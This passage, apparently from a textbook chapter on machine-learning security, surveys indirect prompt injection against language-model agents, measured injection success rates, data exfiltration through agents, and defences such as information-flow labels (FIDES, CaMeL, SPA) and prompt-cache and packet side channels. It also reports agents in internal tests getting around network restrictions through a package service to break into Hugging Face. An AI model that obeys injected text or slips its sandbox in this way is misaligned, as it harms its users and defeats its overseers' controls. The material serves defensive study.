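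Monitoring also puts customers' privacy at risk. PRADA stores some of each customer's inputs, up to about 30 megabytes for a customer who sends 6,000 road-sign images. Blacklight stores only hashes and can delete them daily, so a stolen database would expose less.

An owner can reduce these drawbacks by giving basic access to people who can't prove who they are. The bank could show them only the label, which anyone whose card is declined learns anyway.

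## Trusted users and systems that relay untrusted inputs

A company's spam filter may accept input only from the company's own mail server, which connects with a valid key and passes every check in the previous section. But strangers wrote most of the messages the server relays. Anyone who knows an employee's address can choose text for the filter to read, so for evasion the filter has an untrusted supplier. Gmail's file-type model was in the same position, because Google's own systems supplied attachments that outsiders had made.

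An honest relay helps a little because it doesn't alter messages and can limit how many each sender gets through, but it can't guarantee that their content is trustworthy. To find the real input supplier, an owner has to work out who could have written or changed each part of the input, no matter how many trusted systems have handled it since.

### Databases, feeds and upstream models

Suppose the bank starts taking x2, the age of the account, from a shop's customer database instead of its own records. Previously, a fraudster who wanted a higher x2 had to buy an older account. If customers can edit their own profiles in the shop's database, the fraudster can now enter an earlier date for free, even though the shop is honest, the connection is secure and the scorer's weights haven't changed.

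An upstream model, one whose output becomes another model's input, can completely hide the outsider who supplied the original input. Suppose the bank uses one model to read the opening date from a photographed statement and passes the date to the scorer. A fraudster who fools the first model doesn't need to attack the scorer, which works correctly on the wrong date. The scorer receives an ordinary date from an internal system, with no indication that it came from a photograph.

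A trusted third-party feed can also relay untrusted inputs. A reputable company might sell ratings of online shops that it compiles from reviews anyone can post. Averaging limits the effect of a single false review, which can move the average of 1,000 reviews by at most a thousandth of the scale, but a fraudster who can post 500 reviews can move it a long way.

### When text acts as an instruction

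A language model receives the user's request and any documents it has fetched as one sequence of tokens, and nothing reliably separates the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read. This allows indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows an instruction contained in, for example, a web page that a trustworthy user asked it to summarize.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker typed the prompt. Greshake and colleagues showed that an outsider with no access to the system could control it through text it was likely to retrieve, and demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code completion tools. Text on a web page affected Bing's assistant even when visitors to the page couldn't see it. Attackers can place hostile text on a page that a search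 later retrieves, or send it in an email that an assistant or an automated spam filter reads. They can also trick users into pasting it into a prompt.

Indirect prompt injection and evasion both corrupt a system's integrity through its input, and both can work even if the attacker never sees the result. Injection can do more damage, however. Evading the example scorer can only turn "fraud" into "not fraud", because the scorer has no other answers. An injection can replace the user's task with the attacker's, and so cause any damage the system is capable of, such as deleting files or sending money. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a third party mounts an indirect injection and often harms the model's user, whereas a fraudster who evades the scorer harms its owner. According to Greshake and colleagues, prompt injection also takes less technical skill and money than other attacks on machine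 learning, and almost no knowledge of the model.

Defenders have one advantage against injection that they lack against evasion, which is that the system rarely needs to follow instructions in the untrusted text. An assistant that summarises a page could in principle use the page's content in its answer without letting that content determine its actions. A spam filter can't be protected this way because it has to classify a message based on what the sender wrote.

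This wouldn't remove every risk, because false data can do harm without containing an instruction. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) give the example of an invoice that lists the attacker's bank account. The assistant pays the invoice as the user asked, and the money goes to the attacker. This is closer to evasion, since the system does what it should with a false input.

### How often injections succeed

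The systems most at risk are agents, which repeatedly query a language model and carry out the actions it selects. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, across 41 scenarios. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

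Even an attack success rate of 0.5% offers limited protection, because sending another email takes almost no effort or money. If attempts succeeded independently, 100 of them would give an attacker about a 39% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) of at least one success against the most resistant model. Real attempts aren't independent, since someone who repeats a failed idea may fail every time, while someone with a proven method will do better than average. Some methods found in the competition were of this proven kind, and carried over to 21 of the 41 scenarios and to several families of models.

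Rates were quite different in other tests. For *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran older OpenAI models on WASP, a benchmark of simulated websites. Planted text diverted unprotected agents from the user's task in 15% to 29% of tests on an imitation of GitLab and 36% to 61% on an imitation of Reddit. These figures include diversions in which the attacker did not achieve their goal.

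Newer models seem to resist prompt injection better. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol had one sixth as many prompt injection failures as a production model from four months earlier, though the ratio doesn't show how many failures remain. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recurring competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with rounds up to August 2026, in which attackers try to make agents leak private data, destroy data or make unintended payments.

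Most defences try to make the model more resistant. Developers train it to give the user's words priority over a document's, mark fetched text so that the model can recognise it, or run a detector over the text first. These measures make attacks succeed less often but don't guarantee protection. Kolluri and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Nasr and others defeated one combination of such defences in every test, and twelve more with similar ease.

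*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences of this kind. It argues that a system should treat its model as an untrusted component and check the model's actions from outside. This advice holds even if the conjecture proves too pessimistic, because an agent that reads mail from anyone still needs protection against the one message in 200 that works.

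### When relayed content opens a way out

An outsider who controls only a web page or an email can normally supply input to a model but not see its output. If the system reading that input can send messages or fetch web addresses, the outsider can receive output too. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that make an assistant forward private emails, or include private data in a request to an address the attacker controls. The attacker can then use what one email produced to write the next, and so effectively has query access to the model through somebody else's account.

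Data can leak through requests that don't look like messages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes two real cases in which software leaked data through the background requests it makes to load an image or look up a domain name. In the first case, ChatGPT, the trusted system, had also stored text from an untrusted source in its memory of the user, so the leak continued in later conversations.

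Blocking direct internet access may not close every route. During OpenAI's internal tests, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any outsider directing them. They got around their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages, which made outside requests for them.

When an assistant answers mail or edits shared documents for its user, an outsider can sometimes get private information by asking for it, without an injection. Shim and colleagues tested assistants that had instructions to check for consent before sharing private information. Earlier kinds of request obtained 2% to 3% of the sensitive items, while three new kinds, one of which presented the request as ordinary shared work, obtained 44% to 76%.

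These leaks differ from training data inference because the material comes from the model's context, the text available to it while answering. The documents may be an hour old, and the model may never have trained on them. It can also repeat them exactly without having memorised them, so a single answer may disclose a whole document. Vassilev and colleagues list leaks from connected resources and from users' conversations separately from attacks on training data.

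Training records and the data a model reads during use also need different protections. Differential privacy covers only the training records, so a model trained with it can still copy out an email it has just read. An owner can prevent new leaks from a folder by removing the model's access to it, but what a model learned from a training record stays in its parameters.

### Labels for integrity and confidentiality

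Information-flow control enforces rules about where data came from and where it may go. The software attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label is public or secret. When the system combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind:

trusted + untrusted = untrusted

public + secret = secret

Nobody can yet tell reliably which inputs influenced a language model's answer, so the answer normally carries the labels of everything the model read. For example, a summary of a secret report and an untrusted web page is both secret and untrusted.

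*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also uses a finer confidentiality label that lists the people who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. An integrity label can similarly list everyone who might have written the data, but the label for a summary of two documents then includes everyone on either list.

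Before each action, ordinary code checks the labels against two rules. The integrity rule allows an important action, such as making a payment, only if the decision to take it depended on trusted data alone. The confidentiality rule allows the system to send data only to people with permission to read it. The table shows how both rules apply to an agent about to send a message outside the company.

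| What the message depends on | Combined labels | Integrity rule | Confidentiality rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted, public | Passes | Passes |
| The request and a company report | Trusted, secret | Passes | Fails |
| The request and a web page | Untrusted, public | Fails | Passes |
| The request, the report and the web page | Untrusted, secret | Fails | Fails |

Kolluri and colleagues let an agent send data if doing so satisfies either rule, which blocks only the last row. A user can then deliberately send the report to a client, but an agent that has also read the web page can't send it. Requiring both rules would allow only the first row. The confidentiality rule limits what an injection can leak, but it doesn't stop the injection by itself.

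### One request through FIDES

Once an ordinary agent has read one email from outside, everything it does afterwards depends on untrusted text, so the integrity rule blocks every important action. FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by hiding the email from the model that plans the actions. Suppose a user asks FIDES to read the top three emails and, if one of them requests a meeting, add it to the calendar.

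1. The user's request enters the planning model's context, which is trusted.
2. The planning model asks for the three emails. Their text is untrusted, so FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model has a second model, which has no tools, check the variable for a meeting request. FIDES restricts this quarantined model's answer to yes or no.
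4. The planning model reads the answer. The answer is untrusted, but the owner's policy can accept it because a yes or no has hardly any room for an instruction.
5. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
6. The planning model asks to create a calendar event from that variable. FIDES checks the labels and creates the event if the policy accepts untrusted details there.

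Suppose one of the emails also contains an instruction to send the user's top message to a stranger. Only the quarantined model reads this instruction, and it can't send anything. The email can still make the model return a false yes or a wrong time, which may put a bogus meeting in the user's calendar, but it can't add a new action to the plan.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o and no protection, 152 injections succeeded. With FIDES running but its label checks switched off, 21 succeeded, because nothing prevented the planning model from opening the variables. With the checks on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but the researchers inspected these and rejected them all, leaving none. This result is less surprising because they had labelled as untrusted every field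 that any attack in the benchmark used.

The checks made the agents less useful. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Planner, using GPT-4o | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

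The simple average is 84% for the ordinary agent, 42% for the ordinary agent with checks, and 50% for FIDES. Some of FIDES's loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which the integrity rule forbids. Other failures happened because GPT-4o confused the variables. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's travel result to 68%. The tested version left out the restricted answers used in step 3, which the researchers considered unnecessary for most of the benchmark's tasks.

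### CaMeL and the systems of 2026

CaMeL, another system from 2025, also separates a planning model from a quarantined one. As Girrens and Wang describe it, the planning model turns the user's request into a program without seeing the outside data that the program will handle. CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy for checking those records. FIDES is more flexible about planning, since its planning model can open a variable and accept stricter limits on what it does next. CaMeL's policies can express more than a trusted or untrusted label, but its security depends on correctly written policies for each tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python that is hard to analyse in advance, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

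SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, uses a purpose-built language and checks the whole plan before running any of it. It also keeps the labels on anything the agent stores, so an invoice that the agent read on Monday is still untrusted when the user asks to pay it on Tuesday. Attacks succeeded in 0.0% of cases on AgentDojo and 0.2% on a version with linked requests. However, the label checks made SPA less useful. On AgentDojo it completed 53.0% of tasks without them and 29.0% with them, and on the linked version the figures were 62.5% and 35.3%. The main reason was that the plans used outside data in actions that required trusted data.

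*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the separation between the two models. A subordinate agent that has read untrusted text can still use tools if the labels permit each call.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises FIDES for overlooking what an agent's choices reveal. Suppose an agent reads a secret report and then updates a public web page only if the company made a profit. No text from the report leaves the company, but someone watching the page can infer whether it made a profit. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this gap but argue that closing it would essentially mean banning publicly visible actions once the agent has read something secret. SPA does track such dependencies.

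To stop outsiders from getting sensitive information simply by asking for it, Shim and colleagues built FLOWSEAL, which checks every outgoing message and shared document with code that the conversation can't influence. It reduced leakage to between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items. Assistants using it completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best defence that relied on instructions to the model. FLOWSEAL still uses a separate language model to judge whether outgoing text reveals a protected record, so a wrong judgement can cause a leak.

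### Keeping labels accurate and agents useful

Labels protect a system only if they are correct. Costa and colleagues could label AgentDojo's data by looking at which fields the attacks used, but a company has no list of the fields attackers will use. It might trust email from its employees, whose addresses its mail server can verify with the DMARC standard. But an employee can forward a stranger's text, and an attacker can send email from an employee's stolen account. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that authentication establishes where data came from, not that it is safe.

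Labels also tend to spread. If every result inherits the labels of all its inputs, nearly all data is eventually labeled untrusted and secret, and the labels no longer distinguish anything. It is also hard to choose how finely to label. An email thread may contain a manager's request and a stranger's quoted reply, and a single label for the whole thread will be either too strict for the request or too lax for the reply.

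However, owners already have some of the information they need. Shim and colleagues point out that mail systems already record senders and document systems record who has access. An agent can also label web text by the site it came from. Hiding untrusted text in variables slows the spread of labels. Researchers are also trying to measure which inputs influenced an answer, so that the rest needn't affect its label. That would reduce the problem considerably, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats it as unsolved.

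The other common objection is that protected agents complete fewer tasks. Kolluri and colleagues report a loss of up to 30% of task completion on AgentDojo, but argue that the usual comparison is unfair because real agents without labels often ask the user to approve every important action, and benchmarks that count only completed tasks don't measure the user's work. Their system, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by giving the planning model information about the labels and rules so that it can account for them in its plans. The table shows how many tasks each agent, running on OpenAI's o3-mini, completed without asking for approval.

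| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every important action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

This is a good answer for owners who already require approvals. It's less convincing for owners who would otherwise let the agent run unsupervised, because their agent completes fewer tasks and they gain only security.

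PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which relabels it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs that each need an important action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But the endorsement covers the whole email, so an instruction hidden among the ten jobs becomes trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their experiments that users would judge correctly, but they acknowledge that people who see frequent requests start approving them without much thought.

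A spam filter has to classify untrusted text, and labeling that text as untrusted doesn't make the classification correct. The label can still protect an assistant that reads the mail afterwards, because a message keeps its label when it passes the filter.

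## Trusted consumers with unequal permissions, relayed predictions and timing leaks

Training a model on a document discards the labels that FIDES attached to it. Suppose the bank trains one large model on fraud reports from its retail and private banking departments, and staff in both departments use it. Every user is a trusted employee, but a retail analyst could run a membership test on a private client, or prompt the model into repeating part of a report that the analyst isn't allowed to open. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) points out that training usually discards information about who may read each document, even in systems that make every user log in.

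### A rule for unequal permissions

An old rule in computer security, non-interference, requires that what a person sees must not depend on data they have no permission to see. Wutschitz and colleagues apply it to machine learning, as do Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*. Let a be the set of records a reader may see, and let D and D′ be two training datasets that match on a but may differ everywhere else. A system M follows the rule if, for every input x and every set of possible outputs O,

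Pr[M(D, a, x) ∈ O] = Pr[M(D′, a, x) ∈ O]

This resembles the definition of differential privacy with ε and δ both set to zero. A membership test on a hidden record would then have equal true and false positive rates, which is no better than guessing. The reader can still attack the records in a, but gains little because they could just open them. The rule doesn't prevent evasion or model stealing.

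When several people use the system together, for example to write a shared document, a contains only the records that all of them may see.

### Separate models, modules or retrieval

The bank could train a separate model for every combination of permissions. With m departments there are up to 2^m combinations, so 50 departments could need about a quadrillion models. Training one model per department would require just 50 models, but someone with access to ten departments could use only one department's knowledge at a time.

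Tiwari and colleagues keep each department's influence inside a small module instead:

1. Start with a language model trained on public text. For each department, add a few extra layers, called an adapter, and train only those layers on that department's records.
2. When a query arrives, look up which departments the reader may see and ignore the other adapters.
3. Compare the start of the reader's text with a numerical summary of each permitted department's records, and pick the three closest departments.
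4. Run their adapters and average the predictions, giving more weight to the adapters that have predicted the text best so far.

The choice of modules in step 3 could reveal something about hidden records, even if every chosen module is permitted, because models with many modules usually use all the training data to learn which modules to choose. Tiwari and colleagues use only permitted data to make the choice.

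They simulated departments with 50 Reddit forums and, in a second test, 79 code repositories. The table shows how much each design reduced perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token) compared with a model trained only on public data.

| Test data | Modules, all permitted | One model trained on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit forums | 38% | 48% |
| Code, by programming language | 44% to 62% | About 75% |

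Readers with few permissions gained much less. Access to one randomly chosen forum reduced perplexity by only 11.5% on average, because that forum was usually about a different topic.

The reported overhead is small, at most 1.9% more time per answer and 13% more memory per graphics processor. But the modular system ran its three adapters on three processors at once, so it needed about three times the hardware. Merging the adapters into one avoids the extra hardware, but it lowered the best improvement on the Reddit data from 38% to 29%.

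Wutschitz and colleagues prefer retrieval. The model trains only on public data, and for each query the system searches the documents the reader may open and adds relevant passages to the prompt. They tested this with GPT-3 on scientific articles, treating each article's authors as the people with access to it. GPT-3 received the first quarter of an abstract and predicted the rest. Retrieval from the authors' other articles reduced perplexity from 10.5 to 9.5 on one collection and from 12.1 to 10.4 on another. Retrieval from a random author's articles made the predictions slightly worse.

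They also compared retrieval with separately trained models on 50 abstracts from each collection. Retrieval did better, with perplexities of 7.77 and 8.00 versus 8.39 and 10.3. Both methods could use the full article each abstract summarised, so these figures overstate the help an author would get with a new document.

The experiment probably also understates what training can achieve. Training GPT-3 on the whole first collection reduced perplexity only from 10.5 to 10.3, and training it on the second made its predictions worse. In the Reddit test by Tiwari and colleagues, training on everything nearly halved perplexity. They see training and retrieval as complementary, since training suits large amounts of material and changes of style, while retrieval makes prompts longer and more expensive. Retrieval also doesn't suit every model. The example scorer, for instance, has no prompt for the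 bank to add a document to.

Retrieval makes it easier to change access to individual reports. If the bank withdraws an analyst's access to a report, the analyst's next search leaves it out. With modules, the bank can switch off a whole department's module for that analyst just as quickly, but removing one report requires retraining the module.

All these designs depend on correct permissions. Wutschitz and colleagues warn of mislabelled documents, and of an attacker who quietly gives a victim access to a false document so that the victim's assistant will use it. They suggest showing readers which documents an answer drew on, which helps them spot a suspicious source and decide whether a colleague with fewer permissions may see the answer.

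### Partners who pass predictions on

Permissions apply to the person who queries the model, but someone else may read the answer. If a partner puts its own website or app in front of the model, the partner's users become the real consumers, although the owner sees only the partner's account. Marshall and colleagues call this website or app a "presentation layer" and worry that a third party could use one to repurpose a model and harm its owner or the owner's customers. Their example is an unscrupulous partner that uses a face recognition service to help produce deepfakes.

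A well-meaning partner can also remove the owner's separation between people who supply inputs and people who see outputs. Suppose the bank sells the example scorer's results to shops and assumes that buyers, who supply the payments, never see the scores. One shop decides to show each buyer the score so that honest customers can dispute mistakes. Without any change to the bank's own systems, a fraudster buying from that shop now has query access and can find the right account age in two payments instead of the nine needed with labels alone.

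Sehatbakhsh and colleagues describe a hypothetical loan broker who relays predictions as part of his job and uses what he has learned about the agency's risk threshold to offer lower rates. Governments often rely on commercial firms to deliver subsidised loans and insurance, and these firms sell through brokers and agents.

Monitoring might catch his unnecessary queries, but a busy broker could learn almost as much from ordinary business. Suppose the agency returns a risk score between 0 and 1 and says whether the loan would go to collections. By adjusting made-up applications, the broker could find the collections threshold to within 0.01 in seven queries. If he submitted only real applications, no individual query would look unnecessary, and about 200 with evenly spread scores would locate the threshold about as precisely.

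The agency could return only the decision, not the score. The broker could still vary one applicant's loan amount to find the amount at which the decision changes, but the result would be harder to apply to other applicants.

Contracts can restrict who may relay predictions. According to *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI forbids customers to resell accounts or access keys but lets them build products for their own users, while Anthropic restricts resale without its approval. A model owner can also require partners to attach a different code to each user's queries, so that limits and monitoring apply to individuals. This works only if partners are honest, since a dishonest one could invent the codes.

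### Signals besides the prediction

A person can learn from a prediction without receiving it, because its length or timing may depend on its content. Suppose the bank sends a shop the label "fraud" or "not fraud" over an encrypted connection. Common encryption methods hide the text but keep its size, apart from a constant:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + C

"Fraud" has five characters and "not fraud" has nine, so someone watching the network can infer the label from the size of the message. Sending a single digit, 1 or 0, would fix this. This is harder to fix for language models, whose answers vary in length and usually arrive a few words at a time.

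These signals, or side channels, reveal different things to different people.

| Signal | Who can observe it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A faster first word, or a reported count of cached tokens | Another customer | That somebody recently sent a particular text |
| Sizes and timing of encrypted packets | Anyone on the network path | The topic of a conversation, or parts of the answer |
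| Total time taken to answer | Anyone on the network path | The predicted class, if some classes get longer answers |
| Faster answers to prompts that share only their opening | Any customer | Part of the model's design |

The first two mostly expose other users, the third exposes a prediction, and only the last exposes the model itself.

### Other users' prompts in a shared cache

A language model must process the whole prompt before it writes its first word. Many providers save this work in a cache and reuse it when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the answer starts sooner. If customers share a cache, one of them can send a prompt, measure the delay and infer whether someone else recently sent the same text.

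Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. A victim account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. An attacker account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time to the first token. They collected 250 of these timings and 250 for entirely new prompts, and tested whether the difference between the two sets was statistically significant.

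Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers for at least one model. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure were among the seven, each for a model that turns text into numerical vectors. After the researchers reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or documenting their caching policy. OpenAI fixed the shared cache before the study came out.

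OpenAI and Anthropic also shared caches within a customer's organisation for the chat models tested, and said so in their documentation, so Gu and colleagues didn't count this as a vulnerability. But where employees have unequal permissions, one could check whether the chief executive had submitted a particular confidential document. A company can prevent this by setting up separate organisations for groups that shouldn't share information.

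A cache hit confirms only text the attacker already has. In principle, the attacker could recover unknown text by trying every possible next word and keeping the one that gives a faster answer. Gu and colleagues couldn't make this work because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token. Every guess also enters the cache, so a wrong guess soon gets a faster answer too if the attacker repeats it.

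*CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that the strength of the signal also varies with shared text length, model size, system load and hardware.

### Relays that pool their customers

Separating caches by account doesn't help if a relay sends many customers' prompts through one account. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) asked whether OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many providers' models, undermined the providers' separation in this way. According to Sun and colleagues, Fahey observed cache reuse between OpenRouter accounts, but not when each customer supplied their own provider key.

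Sun and colleagues then looked for the cause. They mostly relied on the number of cached tokens that providers report with each answer, which is more precise than timing. Their test takes four requests:

1. Alice sends a long random text. The count should be zero.
2. Bob sends the same text from another account on the relay. A count above zero means that he has read from a cache entry Alice created.
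3. Alice sends the text again, which confirms that the entry still exists.
4. Bob sends an unrelated text. The count should be zero, or the cache is reporting matches for everything.

They ran this on five open-source programs for operating relays. None of the programs gave each customer a separate provider account by default, and when customers shared one, all five let Bob detect Alice's text at both OpenAI and Anthropic. On OpenRouter, they found the leak for 12 of 28 widely used models. The true count may be higher, because one other model showed no leak only on the route they tested, and the remaining 15 were untested or gave inconclusive results.

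The same study made limited progress on recovering unknown text. The attacker's own guesses affect the cache, so Sun and colleagues made matching guesses in a second context that the victim had never used and compared the counts. On one relay, they used 128 requests to recover eight words in a row, but each word was one of only four known options. With 2,048 options per word, the full procedure would take 98,370 requests, and they found no stable commercial setting in which to extract arbitrary text. The main practical risk at present is therefore that an attacker can confirm a suspected text, such as a leaked set of confidential instructions, or choose between a few possibilities.

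Relays can't always give every customer a separate cache. When customers use Anthropic's service directly, each workspace has its own cache, but an organisation can have at most 100 workspaces, so a relay with more customers than that has to make some of them share. Sun and colleagues suggest that the relay compute a secret code for each customer and put it in the request field that helps select the cache. With OpenAI, this reduced cache reads between customers from three out of three trials to none, and customers could still reuse their own prompts. But OpenAI describes the field as a way to route requests, not as a security control, so a relay can't rely on it to keep customers apart.

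Keeping separate caches now looks less efficient than Gu and colleagues expected. They reasoned that different users seldom send prompts with the same long opening, but *CacheSolidarity* cites earlier research in which up to 30% of requests shared an opening with another user's request. Coding agents, for example, send thousands of tokens of standard instructions before each user's own text. When Sun and colleagues simulated prompts with such instructions, completely separate caches made processing them take 2.3 to 3.1 times as much computation. Sharing only the public instructions, and separating everything after them, added 1.7% to 2.5%. This is a good compromise if the relay can reliably identify where the private text begins.

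*Mirage* (2026) keeps the shared cache and disguises the timing of answers only when it detects a pattern of requests that looks like probing. This preserves more of the cache's benefit, but the protection depends on recognising the attacker. *Mirage* also hides only timing, so a provider that reports cached token counts would have to deal with those separately.

### Topics and answers in encrypted traffic

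An observer on the network doesn't need an account with the provider. Internet companies, governments and other people on a café's wireless network may be able to see encrypted packets. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the packets of a streamed answer reveal the topic of the question.

The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and recorded the sizes and arrival times of the response packets. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money laundering questions and tested them on versions not used in training. On a summary measure of accuracy, the classifiers scored above 98% for 17 of the models. They scored between 71% and 84% for Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models, possibly because those services send more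 tokens in each packet.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected results for a setting where only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could find 5% to 20% of those conversations without any false alarms. The test is too small to support such a precise claim. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions caused a false alarm, the true rate could plausibly be 3/11,716, or about 2.6 in every 10,000. At that rate, an observer who caught 10% of the target conversations would have about 26 false alarms for each correct match. The experiment shows that packets reveal a lot about the topic, but not that a government could safely act on each match.

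The researchers tested three defences: adding random padding, sending tokens in batches and inserting extra packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. The researchers also worked with providers, some of which introduced initial countermeasures.

Packets can also reveal parts of the answer. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work by Weiss and colleagues, who inferred the length of each token from packet sizes and trained a language model to reconstruct likely sentences from those lengths. They also describe an attack in which Zhang and colleagues used the total response time to estimate the number of tokens in an answer, then used that estimate to infer the language of a translation or the class a model had predicted. If the bank used a language model that explained every "fraud" decision but no others, an observer could tell which payments it had flagged by how long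 the answers took.

### Leaks about the model and its training data

Gu and colleagues also used response times to infer an unpublished detail of OpenAI's embedding model, which is that each token's internal values almost certainly depend only on earlier tokens. The model responded faster when a prompt had the same opening as an earlier prompt, even if the endings differed. This suggests that the provider was reusing its work on the shared opening. It couldn't do so in a language model where each token also depends on later ones, because a new ending would change the values for the whole prompt.

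Separate caches don't prevent this leak, because a customer can exploit it using only their own prompts. The provider can turn caching off, or delay answers to cached prompts until they look like new ones. The delay still saves the provider computing time, but customers lose the faster responses, which is a lot to give up to hide one fact about a model's design.

These attacks target recent prompts, current conversations or the model's design, not training records. But if a model trained on private banking reports writes longer answers about the clients they cover, a retail analyst might learn from the length alone that a client's report was in the training data. Tiwari and colleagues' version of non-interference covers where an answer ends, so hidden records must not affect its length either.
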